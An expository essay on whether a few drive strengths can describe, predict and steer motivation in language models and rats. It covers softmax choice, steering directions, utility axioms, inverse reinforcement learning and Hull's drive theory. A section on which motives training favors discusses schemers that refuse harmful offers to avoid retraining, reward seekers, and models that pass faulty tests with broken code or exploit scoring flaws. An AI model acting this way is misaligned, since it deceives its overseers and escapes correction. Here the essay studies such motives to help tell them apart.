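# How Well a Few Drive Strengths Describe and Predict a Neural Network's Motivation

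## What it means to describe motivation with a few numbers

Motivation is what leads an agent to pursue some outcomes rather than others, and to keep going when the first attempt fails. Hunger, thirst and fear do this in animals. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have tendencies that work similarly, such as agreeing with the user or refusing requests that look harmful.

A brain or a large language model has billions of adjustable connections, and nobody can predict what it will do by inspecting them one at a time. A short description of its motivation would make that inspection unnecessary. The description might give one number for the strength of each drive, much as the psychologist Clark Hull in the 1940s gave animals a single overall drive variable, or it might give a position along a few scales inside the network. A developer could use these numbers to measure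 a system's motivation after each round of training, monitor it while people use the system, and predict what the system would do in untested situations.

The last of these uses is the hardest, and a record of past behavior serves it poorly. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about how training shapes the motives of AI systems, argues that different motives can produce nearly identical behavior in training but radically different outcomes in deployment. For example, a chatbot that is honest because honesty serves the user and one that is honest because someone may be checking will behave alike when a check is possible and differently when it is not.

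Several words for motivation are easy to confuse. Suppose a user plans to give a child an adult dose of a medicine, and a chatbot replies that the dose is too high. The reply is the behavior. The intention is the aim in this exchange, perhaps to stop the user from giving the dose. A drive is a relatively stable disposition toward a kind of action or outcome, here accuracy, that shows up across many conversations. A value is a standard for what counts as good or bad, such as the standard that an accurate answer is better than a pleasant one. A priority determines which drive or value gives way when two conflict. The same reply could have come from another intention, such as avoiding blame, and the same drive will produce different intentions in other conversations.

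A drive's strength is a single number for how much that drive influences the agent's choices. A description that includes these strengths doesn't need to list priorities separately, because the stronger drive tends to prevail.

### Adding up the drives

The simplest route from drive strengths to behavior is addition. Score each available action for how well it serves each drive, multiply each score by the strength of that drive, and add the results:

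S(a) = w₁f₁(a) + w₂f₂(a) + … + wₙfₙ(a)

Here w₁ is the strength of the first drive and f₁(a), a feature of the action, is how well action a serves it. Exponentials then turn the totals into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(S(a)) / Σ exp(S(b)), where the sum runs over every available action b.

This is the softmax or Boltzmann rule. With two actions, it reduces to 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between their totals.

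Suppose a language model can either correct a user's mistake or flatter the user. Its drive toward accuracy has strength 1.5 and its drive toward approval has strength 1.0. Correcting serves only accuracy and flattering serves only approval, each to degree 1. The drive strengths differ by 0.5, so the model corrects the mistake with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. If training raised the accuracy drive to 2.5, that probability would rise to about 0.82.

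Strengths of 4.5 and 4.0 would give exactly the same probability of 0.62, so observing more choices of this kind could never distinguish the two pairs. The strengths also lack an absolute unit. Many versions of the rule multiply every total by a constant β, which sets how consistently the agent takes the best option, and doubling β while halving every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So a strength of 1.5 in one agent can't be compared with 1.5 in another unless something else fixes the scale.

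*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the use of exponentials from two requirements on an agent with at least three actions. Better actions must be more probable, and the ratio between the probabilities of two actions must depend only on the difference in their values. Because ratios multiply (the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c is the ratio of a to c) and differences add, the function relating them must turn sums into products, which only an exponential function does.

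People violate the second requirement. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, showed participants a grid with an obstacle and two equally short paths around it. They took the left path 47.5% of the time. Other participants saw the same grid with two more paths on the right that were near-copies of the original right path. The Boltzmann rule counts each copy as a separate option, so it predicted that the left path's share would fall to 23%, but the share fell only to 41%. A language model can word a flattering reply in many ways. The drive strengths don't determine which replies count as the same option, so anyone who applies the rule to a language model must decide that first.

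### When the context changes

Suppose the model corrects 95% of mistakes about medicine but only 20% of mistakes in poems. Solving the formula for the difference in strength gives d = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for the medical questions and −1.39 for the poems. A fixed pair of strengths has only one difference, so no pair fits both. A pair fitted to the pooled counts would predict the wrong rate for both.

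One way to repair the description is to keep the strengths at 1.5 and 1.0 and let the features vary with the topic. If a medical correction serves accuracy to degree 2.63, the total is right, since 1.5 × 2.63 − 1.0 is 2.94. For poems, the degree would have to be −0.26, as if correcting a poem made the model less accurate. That is odd, so perhaps flattery earns more approval when the user wrote the poem. Feature values of 0.2 for accuracy and 1.69 for approval also give the poem total of −1.39.

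The repair works, but it would have worked for any two percentages. It moves the complexity from the strengths to the features, so somebody now has to specify, for each topic, how well each action serves each drive. We would learn something from the two strengths if a rule scored the features before anyone looked at the choices, and the model then behaved as predicted on a third topic, such as legal questions.

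Weights fitted to real language models have the same problem. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models short stories in which a speaker must tell someone what they thought of something, such as a cake. The story gives the speaker's true opinion in stars, and the model picks one of eight descriptions. The researchers then fitted weights for conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and projecting a particular balance between the two. On held-out data, the fitted weights gave an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for weights drawn at random, which is a real improvement over an undemanding baseline. But in all three model families, an instruction to make the listener feel good lowered the weight on truth and raised the weight on projection, so the weights described the model together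 with its instructions.

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found a similar result when they had models divide a sum of money between themselves and another party. They summarized the choices with parameters for aversion to unequal outcomes. Most models split the sum nearly evenly. When the researchers disguised the task, for instance as a currency exchange, the models shifted toward keeping more.

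A compact description could still hold across contexts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for one for belief. They asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and tried to recover all 16 answers from one number per case, the model's degree of belief. Because a single number can encode arbitrary behavior if the mapping from number to answers is flexible enough, they restricted the mapping to a simple form in which a higher belief always makes an action more likely (or always less). For the most capable models, the one number accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in answers that the researchers had held back. Belief about one yes-or-no fact is easier to describe this way than motivation, but the same method can test drive strengths, by fixing the mapping first and then measuring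 how much of the behavior the numbers account for.

### Numbers read from inside the network

One can study a network's internal computations as well as its choices. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called the activation, for the current token. One can picture the activation as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a direction as an arrow in that space. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, one finds how far the activation lies along the direction by dropping a perpendicular from the point onto the arrow's line. This distance is a single number called the projection. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 3 on the direction (1, 0) and of 2.6 on the direction (0.6, 0.8).

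A value direction is a direction along which a trait, emotion or value varies. The idea that such directions exist rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak version, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) puts it, is that networks encode some features approximately as directions, while its strong version is that they encode all or the vast majority of features this way. In the ideal case, the directions are also perpendicular, so changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. Real directions differ between layers and between languages, and are rarely exactly perpendicular. Even the strong version doesn't imply that only a few directions are relevant to motivation.

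The hypothesis is also ambiguous in a way that matters for control. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that it is a family of claims. One claim is that a feature is a displacement, something added to an activation. Another is that a feature is decodable, meaning that a fixed set of multipliers recovers it from the activation. The two are easy to confuse because a displacement and a set of multipliers are lists of the same length. But stretching an axis of the space tenfold makes the displacement's entry on that axis ten times larger, while the multiplier has to shrink to a tenth to keep the same reading. Steering relies on displacement because it adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to try to change what the model does.

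### The statistics of compression

Principal component analysis takes many measurements, such as activations or questionnaire answers, and finds the perpendicular axes that capture the most variation, ordered from most variation captured to least. Variance explained is the share of the measured variation that a description with fewer numbers reproduces. In one language model, four axes out of several thousand reproduced 70% of the variation among 275 role-played characters.

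A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from traits that rise and fall together, and factors can correlate with each other. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked models to rate their interest, challenge, mastery, fear and value for a wide range of tasks. The five ratings reduced to two factors, one for wanting to do the task and one for being able to. The correlation between them was 0.66, so even these two factors overlap considerably.

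Spearman's correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 when one reverses the other to 1 when they match. It suits drive strengths because the two measures don't need a common unit. If ten models rank in the same order by measured approval-seeking and by how often they flatter, ρ is 1, even if the approval-seeking scores don't indicate the actual rate of flattery.

Held-out prediction means predicting cases that were not used to fit the description. Some held-out tests are harder than others, and a new question about a familiar topic is an easy one. Smolin and Wilder used a harder test, fitting their mapping on two subject areas and testing it on a third. For the most capable models, the belief number still accounted for about 60 to 80% of the variation in the third area. The share fell much more for weaker models.

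### Description, prediction and control

A claim that a few numbers capture an agent's motivation can mean three things. The numbers may describe the agent, by reproducing most of the variation in what someone measured. They may predict what the agent does in new situations. Or they may control the agent, so that changing a number changes the behavior that is supposed to depend on it. Evidence for one of these is often wrongly taken as evidence for the others.

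A description can reproduce most of the variation in a network and still miss what determines its behavior. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that has to classify its input by two features, one easy to compute and one hard. Although the final task is the same for both, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the network's last internal layer and the hard one for about 5%. The top principal components hardly showed the hard feature, so keeping only those components would lose half of what the network does. A summary based on variance could likewise drop a drive that rarely shows but decides the outcome when it does.

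A prediction can also be accurate when the account behind it is partly wrong. Daniel McFadden, the economist who developed the choice rule into a forecasting tool, recalled in Access Magazine that his team used it to forecast ridership on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But the team had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. Their forecast of total ridership was excellent, but it would have been a poor guide to where to build parking lots.

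The widest gap is between predicting behavior and controlling it. In experiments by Nahum and colleagues, reported motivation correlated with the quality of the work at 0.33 to 0.41, which corresponds to 11 to 17% of the variance. Prompts that promised money or threatened punishment raised reported motivation but did not reliably improve the work. Prompts that called the task pointless did make the work worse.

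The best direction for reading a trait from a network's activations can be an inefficient direction for steering it. Suppose one entry of the activation equals the trait plus some noise, and a second entry equals the noise alone. The best way to read the trait is to subtract the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise. But steering along that same direction puts half of the push into the second entry, which has nothing to do with the trait. It is better to steer along the mean difference, which is the average activation with the trait minus the average without it.

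Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading and steering in three language models, using a range of directions from the noise-canceling direction to the mean difference. They held the side effects on unrelated text constant, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts reading to directions that have a large effect on later computation. With this restriction, median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma.

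Reading and steering are still related. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored 24 families of concepts by how accessible each was to a linear reading aligned with the model's output layer. The scores predicted how the concepts would rank by steering success, with ρ between 0.86 and 0.91 across five models. A developer can therefore use a good reading to identify traits that are likely to respond to steering, but the direction that gives the best reading of a trait is usually the wrong one to steer along.

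## What a weighted sum of drives can and cannot represent

The weighted sum of drives is a special case of a more general idea: give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher average utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly which agents fit this description. Such an agent has preferences over gambles as well as certain outcomes, and they satisfy four axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain with everyday choices:

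- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

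Continuity also lets us find the utilities. Suppose a chatbot likes giving a friendly correct answer best, a curt correct answer next, and a flattering false one least. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the chatbot is indifferent between the curt answer and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the curt answer has a utility of 0.7. Once we choose the zero and unit, the chatbot's preferences determine all the other utilities.

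The theorem guarantees one utility per outcome, but the number of outcomes may be infinite. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^47 different ten-token replies, and the axioms allow the utilities of those replies to be unrelated. A few drive strengths can replace the full list of utilities only if the utilities follow a pattern that the axioms don't require. The existence of a utility function also isn't evidence of a simple motive, because assigning utility 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else can describe any fixed pattern of behavior.

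### When drives add up

Suppose we score every outcome on three or more drives. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the condition for a sum of these scores to reproduce the agent's ranking: trade-offs among some of the drives must not depend on the levels of the others. Each score may be transformed by its own curve before the addition, but the condition still rules out some ordinary preferences.

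Take a chatbot with drives toward accuracy, approval and usefulness, and suppose it cares about accuracy only to the extent that the reply is useful. It ranks replies by accuracy × usefulness + approval. Here are its totals for a blunt reply and a pleasant one:

| Reply | Accuracy | Approval | Total if usefulness is 1 | Total if usefulness is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Pleasant | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

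The chatbot prefers the pleasant reply when both replies are barely useful and the blunt one when both are very useful. A weighted sum can't represent this with any choice of strengths or curves, because usefulness adds the same amount to the scores of two equally useful replies and so can't reverse their order.

Some interactions between drives avoid this problem. If the chatbot ranked replies by accuracy × approval × usefulness, and all three scores were positive, taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum with the same ranking. But the softmax rule, which turns totals into probabilities, depends on the differences between totals as well as their order. Suppose the total is accuracy × usefulness, and the chatbot chooses between two equally useful replies with accuracy 2 and 1. When usefulness is 1, the totals differ by 1, and it picks the more accurate reply with probability 0.73.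 When usefulness is 3, they differ by 3, and the probability is 0.95. The logarithmic version predicts 0.67 both times. A sum gives the right probabilities only under a stronger condition, which Smith and Dyer call difference independence. It requires that an improvement on one drive be worth the same amount whatever the levels of the others.

Smith and Dyer's example shows how easily an analyst can miss this. A person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a function of consumption. Asked which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, the person naturally answers 0.6, but in the correct additive version the halfway point is 0.447. An analyst who scored quality, length and consumption separately and added the scores could therefore rank lives in the wrong order. A researcher who asks a language model to rate outcomes on one drive at a time could make the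 same mistake.

When a weighted sum fails, the drives may have been badly chosen. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a survey of methods for decisions with several criteria, gives the example of diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Their preferences violate independence, but many specialists blame such failures on the choice of attributes. Adding an attribute for how well the wine suits the food would solve the problem. Likewise, our first chatbot needs only two drives, approval and "useful accuracy", if we define useful accuracy as the product of the two scores. This approach works well when a few such combinations suffice. But with ten drives, any of the 45 pairs might interact, and somebody has to find the ones that do.

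Even when a weighted sum fits, a drive's strength depends on the range of options being compared, so it doesn't measure how important the drive is. Suppose we score accuracy from 0 for the worst reply under consideration to 1 for the best. Accuracy will get a small weight if the worst reply is slightly imprecise and a large one if that reply is a dangerous falsehood, even though the agent is the same. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to set weights by asking which attribute matters more.

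### Goals that unfold over time

A chatbot makes choices in sequence, and whether a reply is good often depends on earlier ones. Reinforcement learning trains a system by strengthening behavior that earns a score called reward, usually assigned at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of such a reward. A weighted sum of drives computed at each step is one such reward, so any limit on what these rewards can express also applies to drive strengths.

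The four axioms are enough for some reward to exist, because each step's reward can be defined as the change in utility it brings about. But Bowling and colleagues note that computing this change may require remembering everything that happened before. They prove that a fifth axiom, alongside the other four, is necessary and sufficient for a reward that depends only on the latest step. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

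Some simple goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a user asks the same yes-or-no question twice, and the model cares only that its two answers agree. It prefers "yes" after a first "yes" and "no" after a first "no", so changing the first answer reverses its preference for the second. No fixed scores for the two answers can produce this, since "yes" would have to score both higher and lower than "no". The reward can represent this goal if it takes the earlier answer into account. A short list of strengths can therefore include a drive toward consistency, but the feature that this drive's strength multiplies has to record some of the history.

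Limits on averages cause a different failure. Suppose a model maximizes helpfulness as long as its average safety score does not fall below zero. Policy A has helpfulness 1 and safety 0, and policy B has helpfulness 3 and safety −1. The model chooses A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose each policy is mixed half and half with policy C, which has helpfulness 0 and safety 1. The mixture with A averages 0.5 on both scores. The mixture with B averages 1.5 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, so it is within the limit and the model chooses it. This reversal violates independence. No weighted sum can represent both choices, because the first requires the safety drive to be more than twice as strong as the helpfulness drive and the second requires it to be less than twice as strong.

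Completeness can fail too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. If an agent has no exchange rate between justice and mercy, any pair of strengths assigned to them will imply a rate that the agent doesn't have.

### Inferring drives from choices

In the examples so far, we knew the drives and asked whether a sum could represent them. A researcher studying a language model instead observes its choices and tries to infer the drives, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behavior optimal, so it fits any agent. They suggested, as a heuristic, choosing the reward under which the observed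 behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

An agent that chooses with some randomness reveals more about its rewards than a deterministic one, because the frequencies of its choices are also evidence. Many different rewards can still fit those frequencies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward that reproduces the behavior. If a chatbot corrects a mistake 62% of the time and flatters 38% of the time, rewards of −0.48 and −0.97 fit perfectly, but they only restate the percentages and don't refer to accuracy or approval.

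An agent's choices also don't reveal why they are random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that two standard models predict exactly the same choices. In one, the agent always takes the best option, but its tastes fluctuate in ways the observer can't see. In the other, the agent values randomness itself. So if a chatbot flatters 38% of the time, we can't tell, even from a perfect fit, whether it has an unstable drive or a stable one that it acts on inconsistently.

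More varied evidence can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for agents with this kind of randomness, observing the same reward at work in sufficiently different environments identifies it up to a constant. The following example shows why the variety matters. A model learns to write programs, and each program must pass a set of tests. The model may have a drive to write correct programs, with strength w₁, and a drive to pass the tests, with strength w₂. In training the tests are sound, so a correct program serves both drives and a broken one serves neither. The probability of choosing the correct program therefore depends only on w₁ + w₂. Then the model meets a faulty test that rejects the correct program and accepts a broken one:

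| w₁ (correctness) | w₂ (passing tests) | Chance of correct program in training | Chance of correct program with faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

The reward functions in the first and last rows agree on every training case but recommend opposite actions on the new one. More training data of the same kind would never tell them apart, but adding a single kind of case in which the drives conflict would.

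This calculation assumes that the model tends to do what its drives favor. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume some version of this, that the agent is optimal apart from noise, and the assumption is wrong in most situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what can be inferred without it. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure, biases included, that turns the reward into actions. Any reward then fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. A chatbot that always flatters may want approval and pursue it well. It may also want to avoid approval and always pick the worst action by its own standard, or it may want nothing and flatter by reflex. All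 three explanations predict the same flattery in every conversation, so observing a wider range of conversations would not show which one is right.

Preferring the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can produce, doesn't rule out the perverse ones. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite. The reflex explanation is also short, since it needs little beyond the behavior itself. A realistic account of a person must specify much more, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that the perverse explanations are simpler than the realistic one. They support the claim about realistic accounts with qualitative arguments and call it a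 conjecture. The result about reversed signs is better established, although it also assumes a reasonable programming language.

They conclude that anyone who infers preferences needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that people share such assumptions when they judge each other. A defender of drive strengths can accept this and make the assumption explicit, as in the softmax rule. The defender can also point out that the argument concerns an observer who sees only behavior. A language model's activations provide additional evidence, though calling a pattern in them a drive also requires assumptions.

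### Which motives training favors

The ambiguity would matter less if training reliably produced just one of the candidate motives. The behavioral selection model, restated in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives reason to doubt that it does. In this model, training strengthens the computations inside the network that led to high-scoring behavior, regardless of the motive behind that behavior.

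A coding agent might be rewarded for the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model that judges its work. A reward seeker wants the reward itself, so it does whatever scores highest. A schemer wants something beyond training, such as long-term power, and it scores well because developers don't deploy models that score badly. A mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and impressing the judge, can also favor the highest-scoring action in every training task. An agent that only wants correct programs, as the developers intended, may score worse than all of these, because it will lose reward if some tests are faulty.

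A short list of drives suits reward seekers and schemers well, because one large number describes each of them. It is hard to tell which drive is the strong one, though, because the two are as interchangeable in training as the rows of the table above. Developers can distinguish some of these models with a test that credibly offers high reward for doing something harmful. A reward seeker takes the offer. A schemer may refuse it to avoid retraining, but a well-intentioned model would also refuse, so a refusal doesn't show which of the two a model is.

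If training produces a mixture of drives, the number of drives depends on how varied the training was. Developers may use only a handful of ways to compute reward, in which case one drive for each might be enough. The behavioral selection model doesn't determine which outcome is most likely. One general motive can cover every task. Narrow drives are faster because they skip the reasoning about distant consequences. Scheming could arise from a great many long-term goals, since they would all lead to the same behavior in training. Nobody has measured how much each of these advantages matters, and real training stops well before behavior is optimal.

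The list of drives may also go out of date. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. It also expects motives to keep changing during deployment as systems gain memory and communicate with each other. But it defends ascribing motives by comparison with people, whose differences in curiosity, status seeking and tolerance for risk lead them to different careers and relationships. The paper gives no data for this comparison, but it illustrates a defender's hope that a few dimensions will remain informative in an environment very unlike the one that shaped them.

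### Drives that depend on context

Shard theory, developed by the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, treats the mixture of narrow drives as the normal case. According to the theory, reward strengthens the computations that led to it and ties them to the circumstances in which they were active, but it does not usually become the agent's goal. These computations are called shards. For example, a robot rewarded for collecting trash might acquire a shard that makes it grab any trash near the center of its view and is otherwise inactive. The agent's behavior comes from whichever shards the context activates.

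One can write this as a weighted sum with an extra factor:

S(a, c) = w₁g₁(c)f₁(a) + … + wₙgₙ(c)fₙ(a)

Here c is the context and g₁(c), between 0 and 1, is how active the first drive is in that context. Suppose the accuracy drive has strength 4, and the approval drive has strength 2 and is always fully active. If medical questions fully activate the accuracy drive and poems activate it to degree 0.25, the model corrects 88% of mistakes in medical questions and 27% of mistakes in poems.

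Five drives and twenty contexts give 100 activations, one for each drive in each context. If these are unrelated to each other, the five strengths are a small part of the description. But activation may follow a rule. If it depended only on how high the stakes are and how upset the user is, with two coefficients for each drive, then five strengths and ten coefficients would cover all twenty contexts and any new one. As with features that vary by topic, researchers have to fix the rule before testing it on new contexts.

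The behavioral selection model allows for shards but gives a reason to expect them to lose influence. Whenever a model has no habit suited to an unfamiliar training task but can work out what would score well, training strengthens the general motive that led it to work that out. Shard theorists can answer that early habits determine what the model tries later. A model penalized a few times for cheating early in training may never try the subtler cheating that would have been rewarded.

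Anthropic researchers have studied an experimental model that exploited flaws in the scoring of coding tasks but behaved as intended in conversation, so drives can be specific to a context. To test whether another model's drives depend on context, a developer could give it an unfamiliar task where it knows what would score well but has no trained habit to follow. If it pursues the score, a single strength for that drive may describe it well. If it instead acts as it did in the most similar familiar task, the developer also needs to know which contexts activate the drive.

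## Animal experiments and the failure of a single drive variable

Each drive described so far has its own strength. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the Yale psychologist Clark Hull proposed instead that an animal has a single drive, and that hunger, thirst, pain and every other need contribute to its strength. Experimenters could test this directly by controlling how long a rat had gone without food, then checking whether one number accounted for what the rat did next.

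### Energy without direction

Hull's central equation is

E = D × H

H is habit strength, or how well the animal has learned to make a particular response to a particular stimulus, such as pressing a bar when it sees one. Multiplying H by drive, D, gives E, the animal's tendency to make the response. The higher E is, the faster the animal responds and the longer it keeps trying after the rewards stop. If E is below a threshold, the animal does not respond.

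The equation multiplies drive by habit because an animal doesn't always do what it has learned to do. A rat that has just eaten still knows how to press the bar, but it doesn't press. If D is zero, E is zero however strong the habit. If drive and habit were added instead, the equation would predict that a well-trained rat keeps pressing with no drive.

An animal has a separate habit strength (H) for every pairing of stimulus and response, but only one drive (D). D multiplies all the habits alike, so it can't favor one response over another. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, called this kind of drive "an engine but not a steering gear".

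Habits mostly determine which response an animal makes, but they can't fully determine it if they depend only on what the animal sees. A rat can learn to turn left for food when it is hungry and right for water when it is thirsty, although the maze looks the same both times. Hull explained this with drive stimuli, the internal sensations that each need produces. The rat can attach one habit to the sensations of hunger and another to those of thirst. In the theory, hunger therefore adds to D, which strengthens every response, and also produces a stimulus that triggers the particular responses attached to it.

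Hull's D behaves more like β, the consistency constant in the softmax rule, than like a drive strength such as the chatbot's 1.5 for accuracy. Suppose a rat's habit of going left has strength 0.8 and its habit of going right has strength 0.5. With D as β in the softmax rule, the rat goes left 65% of the time when D is 2 and 86% of the time when D is 6. Raising D makes the rat follow the stronger habit more often, but never makes it favor the weaker one. In Hull's own choice rule, which was similar, the tendencies fluctuate at random from moment to moment, and the animal makes whichever response is strongest then.

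### Rats at 3 and 22 hours

Stanley Williams and Theodore Perin supplied the main evidence for multiplication. They trained rats that had not eaten for about 23 hours to press a bar for food, with different groups earning between 5 and 90 rewards. They then stopped the food and counted how many times each rat pressed before it gave up. For this test, Williams's rats had gone 22 hours without food and Perin's had gone 3. The hungrier rats pressed more, and the gap grew with the number of earlier rewards.

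Multiplying drive by habit predicts this growth. Suppose D is 6 after 22 hours without food and 2 after 3 hours. With a weak habit of 0.1, E is 0.6 for the hungrier rats and 0.2 for the others, a gap of 0.4. With a strong habit of 0.9, E is 5.4 and 1.8, a gap of 3.6. If drive and habit were added instead, the gap would be 4 in both cases.

The argument only works if the number of presses is roughly proportional to E. If presses instead rose in proportion to the logarithm of E, the gap would not grow, because the hungrier rats' E is three times as high in both cases. Hull could not assume proportionality, because he later related unrewarded presses to E by a curve.

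The prediction about zero drive doesn't depend on the scale. Sigmund Koch and William Daniel trained 32 rats to press a bar after 22 hours without food, and then let them eat until they were full. After eating, the median rat pressed once before it stopped for five minutes. This fits E = D × H if D was close to zero. But by Hull's account, the rats' long time without sex should have kept D higher and produced some pressing. Defenders of the theory replied that a very full rat tends to rest, which competes with pressing.

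Another weakness of the experiments is that Perin's rats learned when they were very hungry but took the test when they were less hungry, so they had lost some of the internal sensations that accompanied the training. That loss alone might have weakened the response. H. G. Yamaguchi avoided this problem by training and testing each group at the same level of hunger. The groups pressed an average of 14.9, 15.8, 24.4, 32.2 and 40.0 times after 3, 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours without food. These averages are fairly trustworthy, since each group had at least 36 rats. But the hungrier rats might have formed stronger habits during training, so the design can't separate the effect of drive (D) from that of habit strength (H).

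Some psychologists concluded that they could do without D. As Young and Brown recount in *Drives*, Edwin Guthrie thought that a persistent stimulus, such as the one from a full bladder, didn't also need to be called a drive, and William Estes and Robert Bolles also questioned whether a general drive was a useful concept. On this view, a fed rat stops pressing because it no longer has the sensations that prompted the pressing. The view less easily explains why rats that had learned a response after 3 hours without food responded faster when tested after 32 hours. The new sensations had never accompanied the response, so they should have disrupted it if they had any effect.

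But greater speed does not necessarily mean more energy. In an experiment by John Cotton, rats ran faster the longer they had gone without food. When Cotton excluded the trials on which a rat stopped to sniff or did something else, hunger made little difference to speed. The hungrier rats were faster in large part because they were less easily distracted.

Hunger also improved rats' choices in some experiments but not in others. In a study by Charles Ramond, one of two bars had yielded a reward twice as often as the other, and rats chose it more reliably after 22 hours without food than after 4. Hull's theory predicts this, because the habits were unequal and a larger D widens the difference. K. S. Teel put four groups of 21 rats in a T-shaped maze after 1, 7, 15 or 22 hours without food, and made them run to each side equally often. The hungriest rats learned which side had the food no faster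 than the least hungry.

Kenneth Spence, Hull's closest collaborator, reconciled Teel's result with the theory by assuming that equal practice produced equal habits, so multiplying both by a larger D left them equal. But Hull had held that only rewarded runs build habits, and if the two habits were equal, something else must have led the rats to the food.

### Reward size enters the equation

In the 1943 theory, a larger reward builds a stronger habit. Leo Crespi's experiments had already cast doubt on this. When he changed the amount of food at the end of a runway, rats changed their speed within a few trials, even when the new reward was smaller. Habits were supposed to grow gradually and last, so they couldn't explain a sudden slowdown.

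By 1949 Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, had given reward its own term, K, for incentive. The equation now had five factors:

E = D × V × K × J × H

V depends on the intensity of the stimulus and J on how long the reward is delayed. Hull also complicated hunger's contribution to D by splitting it into a drive proper, which rises with time since the last meal, and a weakness factor, which falls from 1 to 0 as the animal starves. The product of the two peaks at about 59 hours and then declines, until at about 100 hours the animal barely responds. He also allowed the constants in his equations to vary between species, between individuals, and with an individual's physiological state.

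The 1949 version weakened even the claim that all needs contribute to one drive. It states that at least some needs tend to partially activate habits the animal learned under other needs.

Spence added K to D instead of multiplying them, so that the tendency to act, E, equals (D + K) × H. An animal with no need does nothing in Hull's version, whatever food is on offer, but in Spence's it will still act if it expects a good enough reward.

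### Measures of hunger that disagree

Neal Miller, Hull's colleague at Yale, asked whether even hunger, apart from thirst and other needs, is a single quantity. He compared several measures of hunger in rats, including how much they ate, how fast they pressed a bar that delivered food only occasionally (so they didn't fill up during the test), and how much bitter quinine he had to add to their food before they refused it.

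The measures rose together at first. The amount eaten stopped rising after a little over a day without food, but the rats pressed faster and tolerated more quinine as deprivation continued into the third day. A single drive variable can still explain this difference, because a rat's stomach holds only so much, so the amount eaten may stop rising while hunger continues to increase.

An experiment that Miller published with Clark Bailey and James Stevenson in 1950 gave stronger evidence against a single drive variable. They studied rats with damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Such rats overeat and become obese, so the researchers expected them to be hungrier by other measures too. The rats did eat more than normal rats when food was freely available. But they pressed a bar for food less, ran toward it more slowly, and ate less when they had to lift a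 weighted lid or when the food contained quinine.

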